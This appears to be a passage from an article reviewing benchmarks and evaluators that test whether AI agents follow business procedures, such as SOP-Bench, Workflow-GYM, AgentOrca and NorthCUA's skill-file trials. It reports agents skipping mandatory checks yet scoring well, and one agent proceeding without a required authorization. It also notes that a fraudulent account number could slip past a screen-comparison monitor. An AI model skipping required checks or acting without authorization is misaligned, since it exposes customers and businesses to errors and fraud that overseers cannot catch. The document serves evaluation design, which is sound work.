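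*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes an agent that helped a customer with seven flight reservations cancel two that clashed with others. The agent received a perfect score because the database ended up correct, but the researchers' tool detected that the agent had never looked up the reservations again to confirm the cancellations. This completion check was required by a plan that a language model had written for the task. Finding a missing protective check in the same way would require a plan that includes it.

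### Skipped stages and broken rules

Two benchmarks from 2026 focus on procedures like those companies write for their staff. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 2,411 tasks based on procedures that experts wrote for 12 business fields. The agents call simulated tools that return prepared answers instead of operating a screen. The best combination of model and agent design completed 72.4% of tasks on average, and the best result on each procedure ranged from 57% to 100%. A task counts as correct if the final output matches the expected one. Nandi and colleagues leave measures of planning and tool use to future work, so the scores don't measure how often an agent skipped a stage or broke a rule and still got the right answer.

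A university clinic's registration procedure, whose wording appears in the 2025 version of *SOP-Bench*, tells staff to verify a patient's insurance three to seven days before an appointment and again before the patient checks in. Nandi and colleagues point out that the document doesn't explain why there are two checks. A likely reason is that coverage can lapse in between. If so, an agent that drops the second check as a duplicate will do fine until it meets a patient whose insurance ended after the first check, and a tester could easily create such a patient.

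*Workflow-GYM* (2026) does use screens. It contains 338 tasks in professional software, each with 30 to 110 steps, and an agent passes only if the final file or screen meets every requirement. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 30.67% of the time. One recurring failure was skipping a mandatory stage. The researchers could see this in the record of the run, but it affects the score only if it makes the final result wrong.

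They also gave the agents step-by-step instructions from experts. Gemini's pass rate rose only to 33.43%, while the weaker Seed-2.0-lite's rose from 18.24% to 30.47%. Some models still skipped steps or departed from the instructions. The instructions described individual clicks and keystrokes, so the experiment can't show whether agents would skip fewer steps if they were also given the reasons.

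At least one benchmark scores whether agents make checks that leave the final state unchanged. In *AgentOrca*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 663 tasks in areas such as banking, healthcare and driver licensing. They later renamed the benchmark SOPBench, which is separate from SOP-Bench. Before scheduling a driving test, for example, an agent must verify that the person is at least 16 and has passed the knowledge test. An agent passes a case only if it breaks no rule, leaves the database in the right state, and makes every required verification before acting, so one that skips a verification and guesses correctly still fails.

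The benchmark also varies which conditions hold. In one case the person meets every requirement, and in another the requested time slot is invalid, so the right response is to refuse. These cases combine a changed condition with a planted fault. But the agents are given the rules in their instructions, so the benchmark tests whether they follow a known rule, not whether they could recover one from a recording. They also call tools instead of operating a screen, and every tool call leaves a log entry, while comparing two numbers on a screen may not.

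A log entry showing a check doesn't prove that the agent used the result. Surge AI describes a run from its benchmark HANDBOOK.md, which gives agents an expert-written handbook of 20 to 124 pages. The agent searched for a written authorization it needed, found none, and went ahead anyway. If the authorization had existed, the same search would have looked like careful work. A test therefore needs cases where the check fails.

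### Trying instructions before anyone relies on them

A developer can run similar tests on a skill file before using it. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), from a Shanghai company that builds computer-use agents, describes one such test. When an agent can't complete a difficult task, a model reviews its attempts and drafts instructions. The developers then freeze the draft and give it to a separate agent, which follows it and checks whether it has the intended effect. If it doesn't, the draft goes back for revision.

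In one example, the instructions are for exporting a report as a PDF with searchable text. The separate agent exports the file and searches it for a phrase from the original document. Another task was to build a sales dashboard with vertical columns in specified colors. The first attempt produced horizontal bars because of a confusingly named setting. The agent corrected them but left the default colors, and the result failed. The revised instructions named the right setting and included a step to set the colors explicitly. A new attempt passed all 26 final checks, some of which tested whether the formulas and charts updated when the input data changed.

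These trials show whether instructions work, mostly by checking whether the agent completes the task. A skill file that left out the account comparison would pass a trial on ordinary invoices. NorthCUA's evaluator, however, rates process quality and side effects separately from completion, and it treats procedures that the request explicitly requires as part of the task. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) also scores process and outcome separately. Both approaches could penalize an agent for skipping a protective check if the evaluator has information showing that the check is necessary.

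Comparing a run with the original recording doesn't solve this. After each step, *OmegaUse-SOP* compares the current screen with the one from the expert's demonstration and lets the user stop the agent if the two screens differ in a way that matters. The comparison has to ignore harmless differences, such as timestamps. Account numbers also differ between suppliers, so a fraudulent one could easily pass as a harmless difference.

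NorthCUA's developers also test their automatic scorers on prepared results that should pass or fail. One result contains the correct updates but lacks a required file. A company could prepare its invoice trial the same way, with swapped account numbers, new suppliers, suppliers in the locked record, and large invoices on a day when the approver is away. It could then repeat the trial with one line of the skill file removed at a time. Someone other than the file's author should choose the test cases, because an author who forgot a danger when writing the instructions will probably omit it from the test too.
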